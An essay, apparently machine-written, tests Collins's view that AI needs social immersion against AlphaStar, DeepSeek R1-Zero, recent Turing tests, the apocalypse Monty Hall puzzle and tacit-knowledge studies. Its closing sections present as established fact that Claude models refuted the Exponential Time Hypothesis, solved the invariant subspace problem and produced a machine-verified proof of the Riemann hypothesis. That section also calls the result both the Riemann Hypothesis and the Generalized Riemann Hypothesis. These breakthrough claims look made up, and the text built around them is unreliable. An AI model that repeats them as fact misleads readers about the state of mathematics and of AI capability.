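StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. They see only part of what their opponent is doing. At each step a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices, and a game takes thousands of actions. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, depended heavily on human examples (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

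AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. Imitation alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. It then spent 44 days playing against many versions of itself, and finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. Throughout this second stage, the training penalised AlphaStar for departing too far from its imitation of people, and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy from a human game.

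Vinyals and colleagues measured how much these uses of human data helped in a simplified version of the experiment, with one map and one pairing of the game's three alien and human "races". The table gives the resulting Elo ratings.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
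| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. Without human data, AlphaStar was therefore worse than an opponent designed for beginners. Most of the improvement from adding reinforcement learning to imitation came only when training also kept the program close to human strategies.

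Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground troops. Aircraft might be better, but only if the program builds the right things in the right order and then uses the aircraft skilfully. If it builds a few aircraft at random and handles them badly, it will lose more often, and the training will discourage it from building more. It is extremely unlikely to find the whole sequence of actions by chance, but a recording of a human game shows roughly how the sequence goes. AlphaZero could also look ahead by simulating moves with perfect knowledge of the rules and the position, whereas AlphaStar learned without that kind of search. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a system without some prior knowledge would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies in such a complex game.

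This is strong evidence that human examples were essential to AlphaStar's method with the training it had, but another method might succeed without them. OpenAI Five, a program often cited as a success for self-play, beat a professional team at the similarly complex game Dota 2. Vinyals and colleagues note, however, that its makers designed its rewards by hand, simplified some of the rules and programmed parts of its behaviour directly. People can thus make a difficult game learnable without supplying recordings of human play, though they may have to build their own knowledge of the game into the design.

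AlphaStar also needed varied opponents. Self-play can go round in circles, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepMind therefore created a league in which some programs tried only to expose the weaknesses of others. DeepMind compares them to friends who help a player train. AlphaStar did benefit from this kind of company, though it consisted only of other programs.

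AlphaStar was trained on human examples but did not play just like a person. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, described its strategies and style as "entirely its own". It also had not clearly matched the best human players. Grzegorz Komincz, another professional, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### Reasoning without worked solutions

Researchers have since tried to do for reasoning what AlphaGo Zero did for Go. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with V3, a large language model already trained on human text, and trained it further to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers often show a model worked solutions at this stage, but DeepSeek left them out. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that R1-Zero's rewards came from simple rules. A program compared the model's final answer with the correct one or ran its code, and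 also checked the format of the response. The model attempted each problem several times, and training made it more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored above average.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 71.0 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, up from the starting model's 15.6 per cent. When the researchers had R1-Zero answer each question many times and took its most common answer, the score rose to 86.7 per cent. It had learned to reason much better without anyone showing it how to solve the problems. AIME is far from the limit of human mathematics, although later systems have done original research.

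R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) links the mixing to V3's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese. When DeepSeek encouraged the model to keep to one language, its performance fell slightly. A reader would prefer reasoning in one language, but the reward depended mainly on the answer. Making a machine more like a person can make it worse at the task, as in Turing's example of a machine that is deliberately slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.

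But human examples do not always have this drawback. DeepSeek first trained its finished model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then put it through several more stages of training. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, compared with R1-Zero's 71.0 per cent for single answers. Because so much else changed, the scores can't be used to work out how much the examples contributed.

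*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further by having the model set its own problems about short computer programs. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to work out what the program returns for 3, find an input for which it returns 7, or write the program after seeing that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 5. A computer runs the code to check that each problem is valid and each answer is right, so nobody has to write the problems or mark the answers.

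*LongZero* (2026) describes a series of similar attempts to reduce the human contribution. Some researchers reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, or for being confident, instead of for matching correct answers. In R-Zero, one model sets challenges and another tries to solve them. *LongZero* extends the approach to reasoning about long documents, and the model writes both the documents and the questions. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver.

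The word "zero" in these names can mislead. AlphaGo Zero began with random connections, but R1-Zero and Absolute Zero begin with models trained on an enormous amount of human writing. That training matters for the same reason that recordings mattered to AlphaStar, which is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a machine sometimes does. V3 could already solve 15.6 per cent of the competition problems, whereas a network with random connections would produce gibberish and almost never earn a reward. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a machine can do without worked solutions at this stage of its training, but no evidence that it can reason without human text.

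Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, try to remove the text as well. One part of their system searches the patterns that computer programs can produce for those most useful to learn from, and another part learns to predict them. Neither part trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions on such data improve steadily as the researchers give the system more computing power. This suggests that a machine can learn some generally useful patterns without any examples from people. The researchers call the work an initial proof of concept, and better prediction is still far from solving competition problems.

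It is hard to see how a system trained without human examples could learn English. English speakers call a dog a "dog" and can use "not bad" to mean "very good" by convention, and a machine can learn such conventions only from a source that reflects how people use the language. The rules of chess are also conventions, but they fit on a page or two, so a programmer can supply them all at the start.

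### Small talk before the match

No computer can calculate a perfect game of chess or Go, but Collins points out that both games have a fixed format, rules and end. He mentions an old remark that the ideal AI of the 1970s could make a perfect chess move while the room was on fire. He places AlphaZero within the lowest two of his six levels of AI, partly because it can't make small talk before a match.

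The reply about small talk succeeds if the task is to replace a human opponent, because someone who wants a pleasant evening of chess also wants conversation and a chance to win now and then. Collins notes that AlphaZero would win every time, which makes it a poor companion. But the reply is irrelevant if the task is to win the game, since small talk doesn't count towards tournament results or the grandmaster title.

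The cases in which machines learned a task well without human examples of it have two things in common. Something other than a person can check the result reliably, and the machine succeeds often enough at first, at least in small ways, to learn from its successes. Random play meets the second condition in Go but not, in practice, in StarCraft, where AlphaStar did badly without human examples. Human text helped R1-Zero meet it in mathematics, where the model improved without worked solutions. Fixed rules are a useful but incomplete explanation of these results, because StarCraft has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a mathematical problem has a definite answer but no fixed list of moves.

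AlphaZero's results therefore refute only the boldest version of the claim, which Collins does not hold. The experiments do not refute the narrow version or the one about social tasks, because none of them tested conversation or any other social task. A developer could connect AlphaZero to a language model that made small talk, but the model would have learned to do so from human writing, and whether that counts as socialisation is a separate question.

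### What people still supply

Even AlphaGo Zero started with some knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues list what they gave it, including the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating a position doesn't change its value. They also chose the network's design, which came from work on image recognition.

Under the rules used in China, Japan and Korea, the score of a Go game isn't well defined if play stops before the boundaries between territories are settled. Human players can deal with this because they understand which stones are as good as captured. A program that begins by playing at random can't, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with a formal scoring rule that works for any final position. This supports Collins's view that people often prepare a task for a machine by removing the part that depends on shared understanding. But AlphaGo Zero still excelled at the ordinary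 game in its evaluation matches, all of which DeepMind scored under Chinese rules.

Defenders of the boldest claim would make it much weaker if they counted receiving rules from people as contact with society, because every pocket calculator would then be socialised. Collins himself argues that a list of rules cannot replace socialisation.

People also decide what counts as doing well. Vinyals and colleagues say there is no generally accepted idea of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers, so they consulted professional players and the game's publisher, and limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and a camera view similar to a human player's. Without a limit on actions, a program could win by clicking faster than any person can, which few players would accept as better strategy.

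In chess, a program can be rewarded by code that recognises checkmate, and in a mathematics competition, by comparing its answer with the correct one. Success at telling a joke or comforting a friend cannot be checked this way because it depends on another person's reaction. A machine has to learn about such reactions from people or from records they have left.

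## Tests of conversation, context and expert judgement

Researchers test whether a machine lacks a social education by giving it puzzles that are easy for anyone who has lived among people, or by having people question it and judge its replies.

### Trophies, suitcases and city councilmen

The trophy-and-suitcase sentence that Collins used against translation programs is a Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In his original example, from the early 1970s, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. Grammar doesn't show which group is meant, so a reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations.

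In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern collected such pairs and proposed them as an alternative to the Turing test. They wanted the answers to be obvious to a human reader but hard to find by counting which words tend to occur together. The pairing guards against shortcuts, because a program that associated "too" with trophies would answer "the trophy" for both versions of the suitcase sentence and get only one right, no better than chance.

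At a Winograd Schema Challenge competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. By 2019, several programs were more than 90 per cent accurate, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues. Davis and Morgenstern, who both worked on the paper, had helped to devise the challenge.

A machine that knew 80 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 90 per cent, so those programs were still some way behind people. Collins thought in 2021 that the remaining gap was of quality as well as quantity. But he had blamed the machines' failures on their ignorance of the social world of trophies and suitcases, which he said the internet did not represent when the example was invented. The successful programs had learned from a large body of text, with no physical experience of such objects, and then practised on problems of this type.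 The practice makes their success less impressive, since people need no training in the format, but written text evidently contains much of the everyday knowledge that the sentences require.

### Turing tests since 2025

It is harder to prepare a program for a judge who may ask anything than for a known type of puzzle. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that judges picked each of three AI systems as the human at least half the time, provided the system had suitable instructions. The table combines results from *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), an article about the experiments. The "persona" was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

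| System | Instructions | Minutes of conversation | Judges who chose it as the human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 5 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No persona | 5 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 5 | 21 |
| ELIZA, a 1960s program | Baseline | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 15 | 56 |
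| ELIZA | Baseline | 15 | 17 |

The five-minute experiments involved 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and the longer one involved 205 new participants. ELIZA's low scores indicate that the judges were trying and could recognise a crude machine.

If judges could find no difference between a person and a machine, they would take the machine for the human half the time. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, so they did notice a difference but misread it. Someone who knew about this bias could have chosen whichever seemed less human as the human and been right nearly three times in four. Skilled judges might therefore do much better than ordinary ones, even without new questions.

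Most judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to trust candidates who made typing errors, didn't know things or wrote informally. The undergraduates did better than the people recruited online, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this was because they could ask each other about shared experiences and details of the campus. This fits Collins's view that members of a group can recognise an outsider, though the advantage was small.

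When the models were used without the persona, judges usually identified them as machines. Bergen concluded that the models could appear human but were not so good at working out how to do it. On this view, the person who wrote the instructions supplied some of the missing social knowledge.

### A test in Finland

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) instead described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write its own instructions. It wrote that it should use incomplete sentences and occasional sarcasm, have a faulty memory, and avoid understanding everything too quickly. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human one.

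The researchers ran the test in Finnish in May 2026 and expected the model to fail, because it had much less Finnish than English text to learn from and spoken Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish. In earlier games of this type, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

Thirty-six participants each acted as a judge and as a human candidate for someone else. A judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and tried to pick the person. There was no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Researchers who run such games summarise the result like this:

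(correct − incorrect) / all judgements = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

A score of 1 would mean that every judge was right, and guessing would produce 0. The model therefore passed by the standard Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance, that the judges' success should not differ significantly from chance. This standard is fairly lenient with only 36 games, because the usual margin of error would allow a true score of about 0.36, which would mean that judges were right about two-thirds of the time.

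The judges often went wrong because they trusted colloquial language. In 23 exchanges a judge cited it as evidence that an answer came from a person. The judge was right in two of these, undecided in six and wrong in 15. In games between people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders struggle with a group's way of talking. The machine had learned the style well enough to mislead the judges without ever living in Finland.

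Judges did better with questions that looked for personal memories, tastes and feelings, or for known weaknesses of language models, and were right somewhat more often than wrong. Segersven and Ilkka Arminen had earlier run a test with rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Collins thinks that a newcomer can learn to talk this way from climbers without ever climbing. If he is right, the model lacked the right conversations, though it may also have needed a body that could fall.

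### How severe these tests were

According to *Who are you?* (2026), Turing gave the figure of five minutes in a prediction about machines in the year 2000, not as the criterion for passing his test. So Collins is not changing Turing's rules when he asks for longer conversations.

None of these experiments was nearly as severe as the test Collins has in mind. Jones and Bergen's judges were students and online volunteers, who had to divide 5 or 15 minutes between two conversations. The Finnish judges had longer, but they had no special training and asked only about five questions on average. Nobody systematically tested repair, the skill of making sense of broken speech.

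All these tests were also in writing. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a Turing test for systems that hold spoken conversations. In English, judges took the most convincing system for a human 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real speakers. In Chinese, the figures were 37 and 70 per cent. Collins considers speech the first stage of a child's social education, so this gap is relevant to his argument. But judges can recognise a machine by its odd voice even if it understands the conversation, and a different voice might fix that without any change in how the machine was socialised.

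The written results are still significant. Language models can now take a person's place in ordinary typed conversation with a stranger without most judges noticing, even though they have not gone through any of the three stages of human socialisation. It would be much harder to fool someone about a friend they had known for years. Collins can reasonably say that a severe test would include questions that draw on such close knowledge, but he could no longer expect the machine to fail simply because it did not sound like a member of the group.

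### A sociologist among physicists

Collins and his colleagues also used imitation games to study people, and in one he took the machine's role in the Turing test. *faking versus making*, a newsletter essay, describes how physicists wrote half a dozen questions about gravitational waves and emailed them to Collins and to a real physicist. Both answered from general knowledge, without looking anything up. Other physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to tell which were Collins's. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) notes that he has passed such games twice.

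Collins spent years among the physicists but did not know enough mathematics to do their research. His success is good evidence for interactional expertise because it shows that a person can become fluent in a field without practising it. It doesn't show that conversation is necessary for this fluency, because nobody compared Collins with an outsider who had read everything the physicists wrote but had never met any of them.

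Language models are outsiders of that kind. The newsletter essay discusses whether reading vast amounts of text gives them more than skill at conversation, and tentatively suggests that this depends on the field. In mathematics, a reader can go from published results to new ones by logic alone. This is harder in fields where authorities disagree and later work overturns earlier findings, because a reader has to know whom to believe.

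### Why physicists ignored a paper

Collins and Thorne's main example of expert judgement is a 2014 study about deciding whom to believe. Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper arguing that the standard type of detector could not work. A physics professor had written the paper, and one respondent praised its clear text, equations and figures, but all the respondents recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it.

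Collins compiled eight reasons from the physicists' replies and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the journal, the author or any similar article by him, and the author had few scientific achievements. The journal and the paper seemed to rely on a small circle of people who cited one another. The paper looked like a typical attack on the theory of relativity, a type of argument physicists had stopped taking seriously, and something about its style was wrong. Collins himself added the remaining reason, that physicists' training had taught them where to direct their attention.

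Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models cannot join. They admit that a model might, by chance, learn similar criteria from reading. But a filter based on how often an idea appears in print would reject every radical innovation, and physicists know that they must occasionally take a strange idea seriously. When Joe Weber, a respected pioneer of the field, claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed, his colleagues took the time to consider the claim.

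The physicists' reasons seem less mysterious than this account of how they learn them. A machine could look up the journal, the author's publications and the pattern of citations in a few seconds. Style is harder to describe, but language models are good at recognising it. The study explains how physicists save time, but it did not test whether a model could judge if the same paper was worth following up. It also did not check the physicists' choices against ideas that later turned out to be right, so it is unclear how good their judgement was, even if they agreed with one another.

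### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne did test models on a puzzle of their own, a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat, and offers the contestant a chance to switch to the last one. The three possible positions of the car are equally likely:

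| Where the car is | Box the host opens | Prize for staying with A | Prize for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | Car | Goat |
| B | C | Goat | Car |
| C | B | Goat | Car |

Switching wins the car with probability 2/3 and staying wins it with probability 1/3, so a contestant should switch unless they prefer a goat.

In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave 20 language models a version of the Monty Hall game played by the few survivors of an apocalypse. The contestant had chosen box A, and the host had revealed a goat in box C. Asked whether the contestant should switch, all 20 models recommended switching. A few responses mentioned the apocalypse, but only to add that the mathematics stayed the same. None of the responses mentioned that a survivor might have more use for a goat, which gives milk and meat, than for a car without petrol.

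Collins and Thorne explained the original problem and its solution to people, then asked them the same question and received 14 replies. They left out two that gave no explanation and two that got caught up in disputing the original solution. The other ten respondents all considered that a goat might now be the better prize. One asked for box C, where the goat was visible, which would guarantee a win if the rules allowed it.

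This experiment was small and rather informal. Leaving out four replies made the human result look unanimous, but even if all four had overlooked the goats, ten of the 14 people would still have noticed something that none of the models did. The people also had an advantage, because they had just heard the ordinary version and could easily see what had changed. The 20 models came from only ten companies, so they were not 20 independent attempts.

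It is also debatable whether the models were wrong. The question does not specify what the contestant wants, and winning the car is the usual aim of the game. Two of the people took the apocalypse into account but wrongly thought the odds were now 50:50. The best reply would have explained both choices. Still, people assume that a speaker who mentions an apocalypse has a reason for doing so, and the models had either not learned this unspoken rule of conversation or not applied it.

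Collins and Thorne think that models only seem to become cleverer, because people write down the answers to more and more questions. In one version of the puzzle, the doors are made of glass, so the contestant can see the car. In 2023 ChatGPT still advised switching. It later answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne presume that it had picked up online discussion of the example or that someone had corrected it by hand. But Collins then invented another version, in which the doors are solid and the goats defecate on the way into their boxes. ChatGPT answered this one perfectly, and he and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

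That success is hard to reconcile with their explanation. If nobody had published an answer to Collins's new version, the model must have applied something it had learned from other cases. People do the same when they use an old problem to solve a new one.

Their theory also predicts that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication, because they can learn the published answer. The models they tested are now well out of date, but a correct answer from a current model would fit both their theory and the rival view that models have become better at reasoning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep inventing puzzles and give each one to people and the latest models before anyone publishes it.

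Models can also fail on familiar problems. Collins and Thorne cite a question based on Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which the survival of a cat in a box depends on whether an atom decays. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in the box, and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o replied "50%". So much text discusses the standard version that GPT-4o missed the detail that the cat was already dead. People make similar mistakes, and many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though the ark was Noah's. Such errors make models look less human only if people would not make them too.

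### Questions about gravitational waves

Collins also tried some questions from his adopted field, working with Thorne and three physicists and computer scientists. For one question, they asked models to write up a discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a system.

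Heavier pairs produce waves of lower frequency. For a black hole that isn't spinning, a textbook estimate of the frequency just before the final plunge is 4,400 hertz divided by the total mass in solar masses. That gives about 4 hertz here, below the roughly 10 hertz at which LIGO's sensitivity begins. The physics is available in books, but the models did not apply it. They may have taken the discovery as given because they were asked to write it up. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that devising the questions took considerable expertise, and they did not try the questions on people from outside the field.

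Their main experiment used ten papers about gravitational waves from viXra, an online archive of unorthodox physics, and ten about the fine-structure constant, a number that measures how strongly light and matter interact. They gave each set to a copy of GPT-5.1 and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, avoid comparing them with mainstream physics and give no references that would lead back to the archive. They did not change the model's training. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

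Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. One question was whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant. Ordinary GPT-5.1 answered that nobody had yet explained the constant but that such a law was likely to exist, and the physicists gave this 6 and 10. The version with the fringe papers answered that the constant did follow from deeper principles, and both physicists gave it 1. Another question was whether gravitational waves exist. The ordinary model scored 7 and 9, while the other scored 1 and 0 because it described the waves as something other than ripples in spacetime.

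The experiment shows that someone with no programming skills can quickly turn a good source of advice into a misleading one that sounds just as fluent, which is a real danger to the public. But it is weak evidence about whether a model can recognise fringe science, because the instructions forbade the comparison that would have exposed it. A physicist given the same instructions might write similar answers, though one with integrity would refuse. A better test of judgement would be to give a model the ten papers without those instructions and ask it to assess them. The ordinary model's marks suggest that it had already learned from published text most of what these particular questions required.

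### Feelings, teaching and taste

Fixed questions can test some social skills. Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five emotional intelligence tests. In a typical question, the test-taker reads about a situation, such as a colleague taking credit for someone else's idea, and chooses the most effective response or the most likely feeling. The models chose the right answer 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 56 per cent for people in earlier studies.

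The models scored higher than the average person on a social task, but this does not show that they match the best people. The tests also measure knowledge about feelings better than skill in dealing with them, because they describe everything that matters about the situation in words. Someone comforting a friend has to notice the relevant facts first, and the friend may react in ways that no list of answers covers.

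Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, come closer to testing knowledge that people cannot put into words. They studied how tutors respond when a child makes a mistake in arithmetic. Other researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, with replies from novices and experts, and asked it to infer how the experts were thinking and write its own guide.

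They then gave different guides to people who had never tutored mathematics and asked them to reply to children's mistakes. The table shows how far the novices' replies fell short of the experts', on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Guidance for the novices | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing the conversations | 0.48 |
| The guide based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
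| GPT-4o's guide, written after seeing the conversations | −0.09 |

With the last guide, the novices did about as well as the experts. The model's general knowledge was not enough for this, so it must have learned something useful from the experts' behaviour that they had not managed to explain. The gain came mainly from kindness. This guide told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort at the start and to end with encouragement, whereas the guide from the interviews mentioned encouragement only as one option among many.

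GPT-4o also did the main scoring, which is a weakness because a model may favour advice that resembles its own. As a check, eight human tutors marked a sample of the replies, and the researchers repeated the analysis with other models. The researchers did not measure whether the children learned more. Even so, the study contradicts the idea that a machine can't acquire tacit knowledge without taking part in a group's life, at least for knowledge that shows in what experts write to pupils.

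Collins might answer that people can put this kind of tacit knowledge into words with enough effort. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the harder kind, which Collins thinks belongs to groups. They gathered 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including which jokes readers voted for, which papers won prizes and which stories magazines accepted. They compared how well three types of model predicted the judgements. One used only features that a program can check, such as length. Another added criteria that people can state in words, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The third learned directly from the texts and the judgements.

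The third type did best in every field. Stated criteria could account for at least 85 per cent of the preferences in programming, mathematics, law and journalism, but for as little as 61 per cent in some other tasks, with the largest gaps in fiction and peer review. The gaps tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgement, as one would expect from Collins's theory. Spangher and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap, but do not claim to have proved that it consists of tacit knowledge.

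This result supports Collins's claim that groups share standards nobody has fully written down. But a machine learned part of those standards from a record of the group's choices, which weakens his claim that learning them requires joining the group. How much the machine missed is unknown, because the study measured what the models could predict, not everything the readers and editors knew. Spangher and colleagues think machines may never surpass people in fields such as fiction, where success depends heavily on shared taste.

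## What AI systems have achieved in mathematics, science and other work

In a paper accepted in February 2026, Collins and Thorne forecast that language-model technology is "not going to exceed human understanding". They granted that models were becoming better librarians than people, but thought a model could match a doctoral student only at searching the literature, not at original thought. They called claims that models had reached PhD level a kind of craziness.

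The forecast follows from their view that models improve mainly because people write down more answers for them to learn from. Open problems are a good test of that view because nobody has written down the answers. A model that only repeats what people have published should never solve one.

Collins and Thorne wrote part of the paper in April 2025, and many early results fitted their description. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs the list called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the answers were already in print. Finding a forgotten answer is useful, but it is a literature search rather than new mathematics. Terence Tao, another mathematician, has tracked 32 AI solutions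 to Erdős problems, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers.

Scores on new problems were also low at the time. When the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath problem set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* However, these problems have known answers, so they test skill at research-level mathematics more than discovery.

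### Problems that nobody had solved

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the analysis found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding them.

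One of the disproved conjectures was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, with at most three variables in each, such as "Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays at home". The task is to find out whether any combination of answers satisfies the whole list. With 100 variables, the number of combinations has 31 digits. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis was that any method must still take exponential time in the worst cases. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that this means the number of steps would grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed number above zero.

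Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent shrinks as a share of n, the number of variables, as n grows. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, it would be 10 for 100 variables and 100 for 10,000. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens, or pieces of words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently arrived at a similar result at about the same time.

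In December another internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, which is about operations on infinitely long lists of numbers. One such operation moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero in front. The resulting list always starts with a zero, so the lists that start with a zero form a smaller space that the operation never leaves. The problem is whether every operation of a certain well-behaved type, on a space called a Hilbert space, has a smaller closed space like this, other than the one containing only zeros. The model showed that the answer is no by constructing an operation without such a space.

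Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed counterexamples in the 1980s for a wider class of spaces, but no one had found one for Hilbert space. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) points out that Enflo argued in a 2023 preprint that no counterexample could exist for Hilbert space. The new result contradicts one of the leading experts on the problem, so Claude can't have taken its answer from his latest work. The formal proof is only 3,753 lines long, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of it for human readers.

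### What was new in the Riemann proof

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a nineteenth-century formula estimates how many there are up to any limit. For a limit of one million, it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 here.

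On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program can check that every step follows from earlier ones, and it came with no paper for people to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independently written checkers had accepted it, and its theorem exactly matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted earlier.

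The new idea is easiest to see from a theorem that mathematicians proved in the twentieth century, a relative of the Riemann hypothesis. It bounds the number of solutions to equations in an arithmetic that keeps only remainders. For example, y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions in remainders after division by 7, which can be checked by trying every pair of values. The theorem guarantees that this number differs from 7 by at most 2√7, or about 5.3, and here the difference is 4.

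Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove limits of this kind. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, so there can be at most 12 such points. The limit is tighter when the zeros repeat more often. If the polynomial has a triple zero at each point, as (x − 1)³ has at 1, there can be at most four points.

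A mathematician can check that a zero of a polynomial repeats by differentiating the polynomial and seeing whether its slope is zero there too. Prime numbers are whole numbers, and differentiating a whole number makes no obvious sense, so Stepanov's method did not carry over to Riemann's problem.

Alpöge had a simplified setting in which two different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then suggested replacing repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link would replace one extra repetition. For primes up to a limit X, the chain would have about √X links, or 1,000 links for a limit of one million. Theta lifts were an established tool, but using so many of them to imitate differentiation was a startling idea that would have been considered original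 if a doctoral student had suggested it.

Claude also produced new mathematics with less guidance. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of a Claude agent that worked for three and a half hours in August on the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Another copy of Claude had given it an idea to develop. The agent found that the idea led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a different way and got a result by a route its instructions had not suggested. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the hypothesis.

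Collins and Thorne argue that statistics count against new ideas. This is a good objection to a model that only continues text in likely ways, but a model that can test what it tries may keep an unlikely idea because it works.

Their forecast was about "understanding", and they deliberately leave open whether models have any. On one reading, the Riemann proof is a case of a machine exceeding human understanding, since people accepted it before anyone could follow all of it. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 assumptions that it did not prove. On another reading, the machine has no understanding and so can't exceed anyone's. The results of autumn 2026 contradict the claim about original thought on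 either reading.

### An enzyme, future events and other people's code

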